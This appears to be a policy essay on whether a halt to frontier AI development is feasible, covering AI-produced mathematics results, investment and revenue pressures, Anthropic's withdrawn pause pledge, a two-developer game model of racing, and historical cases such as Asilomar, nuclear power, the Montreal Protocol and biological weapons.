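General AI models have begun to produce research results themselves, most visibly in mathematics, which weakens the argument, encouraged by AlphaFold, that science needs only narrow AI. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased frontier model. They cover 372 families of results and include solutions to hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to an algebra question open since the 1940s.

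Nobody yet knows how many of the results are correct. About 42 per cent of the main ones come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant enough, so the model's success rate can't be worked out from the number of manuscripts. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish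 the failures too.

A Lean proof also establishes only the exact statement written in its code. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Later in October the company claimed a result on another famous problem, in mathematical physics, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

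If most of these results hold up, general models can already answer questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or regulator. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggested that this ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, but that is still a hope.

The evidence from biology is thinner. Reuters reported that Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But according to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude was a useful assistant to people who had already done years of work, and the episode is weak evidence that a general model can make biological discoveries on its own.

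The mathematics also shows that the benefits a halt would forgo depend on when it starts. If these results needed a much stronger model than GPT-4, a lasting halt in 2023 would have prevented them, whereas a halt today could leave the model that produced them running. But Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can cause catastrophe merely by running, or can do much of the work of AI development, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models. In their 2025 draft, they thought existing models had probably not reached that point. By Amodei's account, recursive self-improvement is now under way, so a halt today might also have to restrict some existing models, which would take away benefits people already have.

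### Amodei's case for faster biology

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest account of what frontier progress might add. It describes "powerful AI", which would be, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a description he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. This is his reply to biologists, who often object that AI can only analyse the data they give it. AlphaFold can't do any of this work because it solves only the problem its developers built it for.

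Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on talent, since the same few researchers tend to make them, often with little money, and many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI researchers could work on them at the same time. He guesses that powerful AI would make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

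The evidence for this guess has other explanations. The same researchers may keep making discoveries partly because early success brings them better laboratories and students. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed chance only in hindsight. Biologists had many other ideas in those 25 years that looked as good and led nowhere, and a cleverer researcher would still have had to test them. Amodei's proof of principle is AlphaFold, which he acknowledges is a narrow tool, so it supports Aguirre's position at least as well as his own. Still, even if powerful AI only doubled the rate of major discoveries instead of multiplying it by ten, a halt of several decades would forgo many medical advances.

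### What more intelligence cannot quickly speed up

Amodei himself describes much of what would slow a virtual biologist. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months and human trials take years, and the data are often too noisy to isolate a single cause. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He is more hopeful about clinical trials, because he thinks they are slow largely when a drug barely works, and he notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But trials can go faster in a pandemic because many volunteers are exposed to the virus within weeks. When a disease progresses slowly, patients must take a drug for a long time before its effect is visible, as in the phase 3 trial of rentosertib.

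Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put much more weight on such limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. A breakthrough in methods can come suddenly, but organisations can adopt AI only as fast as they can change their habits and rules. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. They expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and think there is good reason for that. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

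If they are right, a halt of a few years would forgo fairly few benefits at first, because hospitals and schools would still be learning to use existing models when it ended. They do not favour a halt, since they expect the same slow adoption to give society time to deal with the dangers. Slow adoption is also a problem for Aguirre, whose argument relies on existing tools delivering most of the benefits. The clinical officers in Nairobi already had a capable model but did not use much of its advice.

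Amodei accepts that these obstacles would hold AI back at first, but he expects it to find ways around them. It might, for example, develop cell models or simulations that predict a drug's effect in people so well that fewer trials fail. Nobody can test this before such AI exists. So far AI has shortened the search for drug candidates and left the trials about as long as before, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. But those systems were much weaker than the one Amodei has in mind, so we can infer little from them about what it could do.

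### Who would pay for the rest

A halt could also reduce the benefits that need no frontier progress, because much of the money for them comes from companies and investors betting on frontier AI. Aguirre himself puts investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and he thinks companies spend it largely in the hope of automating human work. Investment made in that hope has also funded narrow AI. Google DeepMind, which was founded to build AGI, made both AlphaFold and GNoME. Developers also often "distil" small general models from larger ones, training the small model to imitate the large one. Without new large models, developers would lose one of the main ways to improve the small models that clinics and schools can afford.

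Aguirre expects companies to shift their spending towards making smaller systems better and more specialised. This is plausible for products that already earn money, since a company that stops paying for ever larger training runs can spend more on its customers. It is less plausible for scientific tools that may take years to pay off. Specialised companies such as Insilico have their own investors, but those investors would have less to spend if a halt made AI shares collapse. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Governments could make up some of the loss. Aguirre proposes a national investment project for AI in science, run by the US Department of Energy with the country's main funders of scientific and medical research. If governments set up such a programme before a halt began, narrow AI for medicine and materials would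 depend much less on how investors reacted.

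## How expected gains push companies and states to continue

Companies that expect large profits from AI attract investors, then use the money to sign contracts they can honour only if sales keep growing. Governments come to count on the same growth. Every company and state also fears that a rival will take whatever it gives up, so even people who take the dangers seriously find it hard to stop.

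### Profits, investment and obligations

AI companies already have large sales. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. In November the company reported a run rate of $81 billion, roughly its revenue for a year if recent sales continued. But it warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. OpenAI's growth seems to have stalled already. Unnamed sources cited in The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* put its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as in September and nearly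 20 per cent below its own target.

Investors are betting on much larger profits. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That valuation is more than 20 times its yearly run rate. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of this pays for ordinary cloud computing, so the totals overstate what the four companies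 spend on frontier AI.

AI companies have also promised to spend money they do not yet have. Anthropic has committed to pay about $895 billion, mostly for computing power, with $70 billion due before September 2027. Its share sale raised about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That covers the $70 billion but is less than a tenth of the total. The rest has to come from customers or new investors, and Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Customers can switch to a rival with a better model, so a company with such commitments takes a large risk if it stops improving its own.

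If every developer stopped, however, customers would have no better model to switch to. Companies could use their computing power to run existing models without paying to train new ones. The industry critic Ed Zitron, quoted by MyJoyOnline, thinks profit margins might even improve, although he expects Chinese laboratories to copy the American models. The commitments are therefore a much stronger reason against stopping alone than against stopping together. A general halt would still hurt investors who had paid for growth that existing models cannot deliver.

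Investors can also slow development. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent in a day after the company announced record capital spending and disappointing earnings. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52 per cent of fund managers surveyed in November expected at least one large data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies to spend more. Despite this pressure, Amazon and Alphabet both plan to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars. If money did run short, a company in urgent need of revenue might instead release its next model sooner, with less testing.

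Companies and investors with this much at stake also try to influence the rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is taking part in OpenAI's latest funding round, backed Leading the Future. This political fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards. Some investors accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect its own lead, according to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026).

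Some governments need little lobbying because they already rely on AI for economic growth. In a report carried by MyJoyOnline, a former adviser to the British government said that "there is no plan B".

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Competition has already led Anthropic to withdraw a promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards for its models. The company removed the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

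The reasoning behind the new condition is that a developer that is far ahead can stop for a while and still be ahead when it resumes. But Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have such a lead. Defenders of the change can argue that a careful company that pauses alone lets careless ones take the lead. Critics can answer that a promise gives no protection if the company withdraws it once it starts to hurt its business. Both arguments concern a company acting alone, so they don't show what Anthropic would do if its competitors had to stop too.

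On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He can resist shareholders better than most chief executives can, because Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the shareholder votes through a single special share. However, competition was enough to make the company drop its earlier pledge nine months before it had any public shareholders, and it still has competitors.

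Other developers reason the same way. Everyone the correspondent spoke to said that even if their own company paused, others would not. The correspondent compared this to the campaign for nuclear disarmament, when nobody wanted to go first.

### The responses of Washington and Beijing

American politicians gave a similar reason for rejecting a slowdown after Amodei called for one on 12 September 2026. The next day, President Donald Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A day later he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that only China was happy about. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

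Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with industry leaders, according to WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told AI companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that they may stop without permission, but his advice doesn't address the competitors who would carry on.

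Beijing objected to the terms of Amodei's proposal. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, but in the same essay he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from the country. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

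China rejected a plan meant to keep it behind, so its response is weak evidence about whether it would accept a halt that bound both countries equally. Its officials worry about AI too. Chen Yixin, a top security official, warned the same weekend that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. But an official who mainly fears AI in foreign hands may conclude that China should build more AI itself.

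After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither step commits either government to slowing AI development.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when such rivalry makes a halt impossible. Two developers, which could be companies or states, each decide whether to continue or stop. If only one continues, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If both continue, they share the market and gain 5 each. If both stop, each gains 2 from its existing products.

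Continuing can also cause a catastrophe that costs each developer an amount L, no matter which of them caused it. The chance of this is 5 per cent if one developer continues and 7 per cent if both do. The average result for each developer is therefore:

- 2 if both stop
- 10 − 0.05L if it continues alone
- −0.05L if it stops alone
- 5 − 0.07L if both continue

The numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the size of the loss.

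| Loss L | Both stop | Continues alone | Stops alone | Both continue | Best choice for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5 | −5 | −2 | Continue, whatever the other does |
| 200 | 2 | 0 | −10 | −9 | Stop only if it expects the other to stop |
| 300 | 2 | −5 | −15 | −16 | Stop, whatever the other does |

At a loss of 100, a developer that expects its rival to stop gets 5 by continuing and 2 by stopping, so it continues. If it expects its rival to continue, it gets −2 by continuing and −5 by stopping, so it still continues. Both developers end up with −2, although each would have got 2 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that nobody will stop usually have it in mind.

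If the loss is 200, each developer does best to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues. This is a trust dilemma, because each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the loss is 300, each developer stops even if its rival continues.

A developer whose rival stops will also stop once L is above 160, because 10 − 0.05L is then less than 2. A developer whose rival continues will stop once L is above 250, because 5 − 0.07L is then less than −0.05L.

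Larger gains raise both thresholds. If a developer gains 20 by continuing alone, and each gains 10 when both continue, the thresholds become 360 and 500. Two developers who would both have stopped at a loss of 300 now both continue, although the technology is as dangerous as before. So the argument that large gains make a halt harder is correct.

But large gains alone do not make a halt futile, because penalties can deter developers who fear the loss too little to stop on their own. At a loss of 100 in the original game, a developer that breaks an agreement to stop gets 5 instead of 2. An expected penalty above 3 removes that advantage and makes joint stopping stable. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch only half the cheats, the penalty must be above 6. With the doubled gains, the expected penalty would have to be above 13.

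Whether a halt is futile thus depends on the gains and also on how bad the developers think the loss would be, what they expect of each other and whether anyone punishes cheating. It also depends heavily on how much danger a second developer adds. If a rival will continue anyway, a developer that joins it raises the chance of catastrophe by only 2 percentage points, from 5 to 7 per cent, which is why "others will build it anyway" is such a persuasive reason to continue. If the second developer added 5 points instead, the higher threshold would fall from 250 to 100.

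L is also the loss to the developer, which may be much smaller than the loss to the world. A company cannot lose more than it owns, however many people its product harms, although its staff could lose their lives. Legal liability makes the company bear more of the harm, and Sacks suspected that fear of lawsuits was one reason AI companies wanted to slow down. Governments should care about harm to all their citizens, but this changes their choice only if they believe the warnings, and Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen".

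The game leaves out important features of real AI development. Developers choose repeatedly, so each can respond if the other cheats, which makes cooperation easier. Cooperation is harder with more than two developers, or if one expects to gain so large a lead that its rivals could never respond.

### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

If the loss is 200, stopping is the better choice for a developer that thinks the chance its rival will stop, q, is more than one in three. Stopping gives 2 if the rival stops and −10 if it continues, for an average of 2q − 10(1 − q). Continuing gives 0 if the rival stops and −9 if it continues, for an average of −9(1 − q). Stopping is therefore better by 3q − 1 on average, which is above zero when q is above one third.

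Suppose both developers have heard that superintelligence is inevitable, and each puts the chance that the other will stop at 20 per cent. Both continue and end up with −9, and the prediction seems correct. If each had put the chance at 50 per cent, both would have stopped and ended up with 2. The gains and dangers are the same in both cases, so the developers continued in the first because each thought the other was unlikely to stop.

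Beliefs about what the other developer will do change the outcome only between the two thresholds. At a loss of 100 both developers continue even if each is sure that the other will stop, and at 300 both stop even if each is sure that the other will continue. Inevitability is therefore a self-fulfilling prophecy only in some cases. It could be one if American and Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI enough to prefer a joint halt but do not trust each other to keep it. In September 2026 both governments expressed plenty of distrust, but Trump, at least, showed little fear. If he meant what he said, more trust in China would not have been enough to change his policy.

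The developers of the atomic bomb misjudged a rival. Many of the scientists who worked on the American bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942, Germany had given up trying to build a bomb in time for the war. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to fear, he left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed because by then they had other reasons to finish the work.

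### The unilateralist's curse

The developers in the game have conflicting interests. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem that arises even among people who all want the best for everyone. They consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone, and each member acts if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. Since nobody's estimate is perfect, the member who most overestimates the benefits decides for all the others.

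Suppose that building a certain AI system would do more harm than good, and that each capable developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the opposite. With one developer, the chance that somebody builds the system is 10 per cent. If developers judge independently, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent, with five developers and to about 88 per cent with twenty. The risk grows only because more developers could make the mistake, even though none has become greedier or more careless.

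The real effect is probably smaller, because developers read the same research and talk to one another, so their judgements are not independent. For now, the cost of frontier AI also limits how many can make the mistake, since few organisations can commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. If the cost of building dangerous systems falls, as OpenAI predicted in 2023, more organisations will be able to build them, and the curse will get worse.

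Bostrom and his colleagues propose that members of such a group should give weight to what the others think and sometimes hold back even when they believe acting would be right, for example by following a majority vote. This would help among developers who share the same aims, but a developer who wants to win would ignore the vote. Deference also has a drawback when the majority is too cautious. If every party to a halt had to agree before anyone could resume development, the most pessimistic party would decide, and the halt might last long after development had become safe.

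### Whether racing defeats the racer's own aims

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence would make states less safe, even though states usually race to become safer. The paper starts from two assumptions that could lead the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage decisive enough to defeat any rival. The other is that states act rationally and understand what is at stake.

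If both assumptions are true, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to sabotage the leader's project, or even go to war, before the project is finished. The leader has little time for safety work and may lose control of what it builds. Even if it keeps control, the few people who command the system could become too powerful for courts, parliaments or voters to restrain, so a democracy that raced to protect itself could lose its freedom by winning. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone hold back, and that cooperation is achievable. In the game above, they add war and the loss of democracy to L, which could raise it above the lower threshold.

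One reply is that a large lead can make a race safer. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy American lead would leave time to solve safety problems. Amodei similarly wants stricter chip controls so that companies outside China can slow down without China catching up. This is a serious answer to the danger of losing control of AI, but it works only if the leader slows down. It also does little to reduce the danger of war, since a rival that falls further behind has more reason to fear the leader.

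Others may doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, armies will too, and a rival would have time to respond. That makes a desperate attack less likely, but it also weakens the case for racing, because coming second would not be a disaster. States would still compete for ordinary economic gains, but Katzke and Futerman's argument applies much less to that competition.

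Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states understand the stakes is the hardest to reconcile with the events of September 2026. According to WSVN, Trump suggested that winning would help deal with AI's risks, whereas Katzke and Futerman think that trying to win is a large part of the danger. A government that shares Trump's view will keep racing even if Katzke and Futerman are right. Their argument therefore gives leaders a good reason to change course, but it is a poor predictor of what leaders will do before they accept it.

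## Valuable technologies that were slowed or stopped

People have deliberately held back quite a few valuable technologies, so large gains do not always overcome caution. But a halt on frontier AI would have to withstand unusually strong pressure, and the relevance of these precedents depends largely on how closely they resemble the AI case.

### The case that restraint is common

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who call technology unstoppable overlook how few possible technologies anyone pursues. Her first examples are machines that nobody builds because they would only harm their makers. She argued that AI that would probably destroy the world belongs with these, and that developers would build it only by mistake.

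That argument works only if developers believe the warnings, so she also lists technologies that she guesses are very valuable but that concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and much medical research. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

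Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than they look even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that the mould that produces penicillin affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. This example offers little reassurance about AI, because some of the world's richest companies already back it.

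The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. According to Maas, some projects ended because they cost too much or because officials fought over them, but in a few, governments seem to have worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

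AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three technologies that the group studied in more depth: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering would cool the planet by, for example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. These trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

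AI Impacts compared these sums with yearly funding for AI, then about $100 billion, to show how large the temptations were. The comparison is out of date, because companies now spend far more on AI. The group also acknowledges that most of the benefits would have gone to the public, so perhaps no single company or official was tempted by anything close to the full amount.

### The case that technology gets built anyway

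Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the best-known statement of the opposite view. In the version Grace quotes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, people will obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) describes one force that could make this true. When a country or culture stopped growing in the past, others kept growing until they could invade it or force it to reform.

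The conjecture would be true whether people first built superintelligence in 2030 or in 2300, so it counts against a permanent ban but not against a conditional halt. Bostrom also discusses a stronger argument, that blocking research is futile because somebody else will always do it, but Grace reads him as rejecting it.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who think AI could cause explosive economic growth, consider it unlikely that regulation would prevent it. They accept that rules might delay it, but they see no good reason to think that governments could keep growth at its usual rate for several decades. AI could be worth far more than any other recent invention, so governments would face great pressure to weaken the rules and companies to evade them.

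Their main historical example is England during the Industrial Revolution. The country banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but from the 1780s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints. By the 1840s the government had seen that the bans were futile and repealed them. However, England was trying to keep a useful technology for itself, and other countries had good reason to help the smugglers. The episode is a better guide to whether the United States can keep advanced chips from China than to whether the two countries could together stop a technology they both feared.

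A second argument is that a fixed limit on training compute would become less effective as algorithms improve. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision. By one estimate it halves every 16 months, and by the other every nine. If frontier models followed these rates, developers could match a system five years later with about a thirteenth or a hundredth of the original computing power. To keep the limit effective, governments would have to keep lowering it or also restrict research on algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that frontier training is easier to regulate for now because it needs large facilities, and that the historical record is sparse because hardly any technology has been able to raise output tenfold.

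The two later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the belief that nobody can prevent automation. They and a colleague went further in an essay quoted in Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*. They argue that countries could easily restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job. Nuclear weapons, they say, had no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Drago, who runs another AI company, objects that nobody could refute this view, because its defenders can say that any unbuilt technology must not have been decisive. He is right if they judge a technology's importance only afterwards. But anyone can check in advance whether a technology has a good substitute, and in several of the following cases, whether one existed made a large difference.

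### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In a letter published in July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

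No treaty or inspectors enforced the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. The field was small enough for researchers to know roughly what their rivals were doing, and as far as anyone knows they all complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The rules required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules binding on the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

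The scientists gave up only about seven months of certain experiments. But they stopped, worked out safety rules and started again, which is what supporters of a conditional halt want. The pause also came before there was much money in the field. Investors founded Genentech, the first big company to use the method, in 1976. A year later, a university team in San Francisco that was racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

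### Human cloning and inherited gene editing

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many people expected a cloned human to follow. According to *the myth of technological inevitability*, the magazine WIRED regularly argued between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was the future and everyone should get used to it. Nearly thirty years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, but the United Nations declaration against it is not binding and the United States has no federal ban.

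Restraint only partly explains why human cloning has not gone ahead. Cloning often fails or produces sick animals, and few people want a cloned child when fertility clinics offer other ways to have a child. Countries therefore gave up little by forgoing it. The case shows that people can be wrong when they call a technology inevitable, but it doesn't show that people will forgo something they badly want.

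Editing the genes of human embryos might one day prevent inherited diseases, and the changes would pass to later generations. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until the method was safe and had broad public support, but nobody was responsible for checking that scientists complied. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans but raised no public alarm. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

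Grace counts this field as a success because countries that could gain a competitive edge from editing people have barely tried, even without an explicit agreement. The norm deterred nearly everyone, and China punished He Jiankui for breaking it. But it did not prevent the births, which he made public himself. The damage was limited to three children and their descendants, whereas a similar breach by an AI developer could do far more.

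### Nuclear power

Local protests against nuclear power grew into national movements, and individual countries held the technology back without an international agreement. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the American resistance from 1964, when opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close its reactors in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, and shut the last one in 2023.

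In the United States, regulation slowed nuclear power without banning it. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost of new plants by a steady percentage, as usually happens with a new technology. Once companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the high costs then discouraged further building. Regulators also had little reason to be lenient, because the public would blame them for an accident but give them no credit for cheap electricity.

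Restrictions on nuclear power have lasted for decades in some countries, and a company cannot secretly build a power station. But the restrictions never applied everywhere. France built reactors while Italy closed its own, and more than 400 still operate worldwide. The case also shows that caution can do harm. AI Impacts estimates that rejecting nuclear power causes thousands of deaths a year, and thinks the public is gravely mistaken to support the current safety rules.

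### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to stop production almost entirely by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

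The prospect of substitutes made this much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, first opposed limits but came to support them in 1986. By then it thought it could develop replacements within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it could sell these to the same customers. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

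Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production of ozone-depleting gases each year, and scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The violators escaped notice for several years, but there were too few of them to undo the treaty, which has now held for more than 35 years.

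### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little, and officials feared that poorer enemies could copy cheap biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

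The Soviet Union, one of the convention's most important members, broke it from the start and for about 17 years. After signing, it expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

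The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme, and nearly 190 countries now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has made these weapons disreputable enough that no government openly defends having them. But it failed badly at stopping a determined state. Attempts to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol.

### How closely the cases resemble frontier AI

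| | Private gain | Military value | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Small at first | Possible | A small research field | Low, but researchers knew one another | Weakened bacteria for most experiments |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Small | Little | Many laboratories and clinics | Low | Other fertility treatment, embryo screening |
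| Nuclear power | Large but slow | Indirect, through nuclear fuel | Many states and utilities | High | Coal, gas, later renewables |
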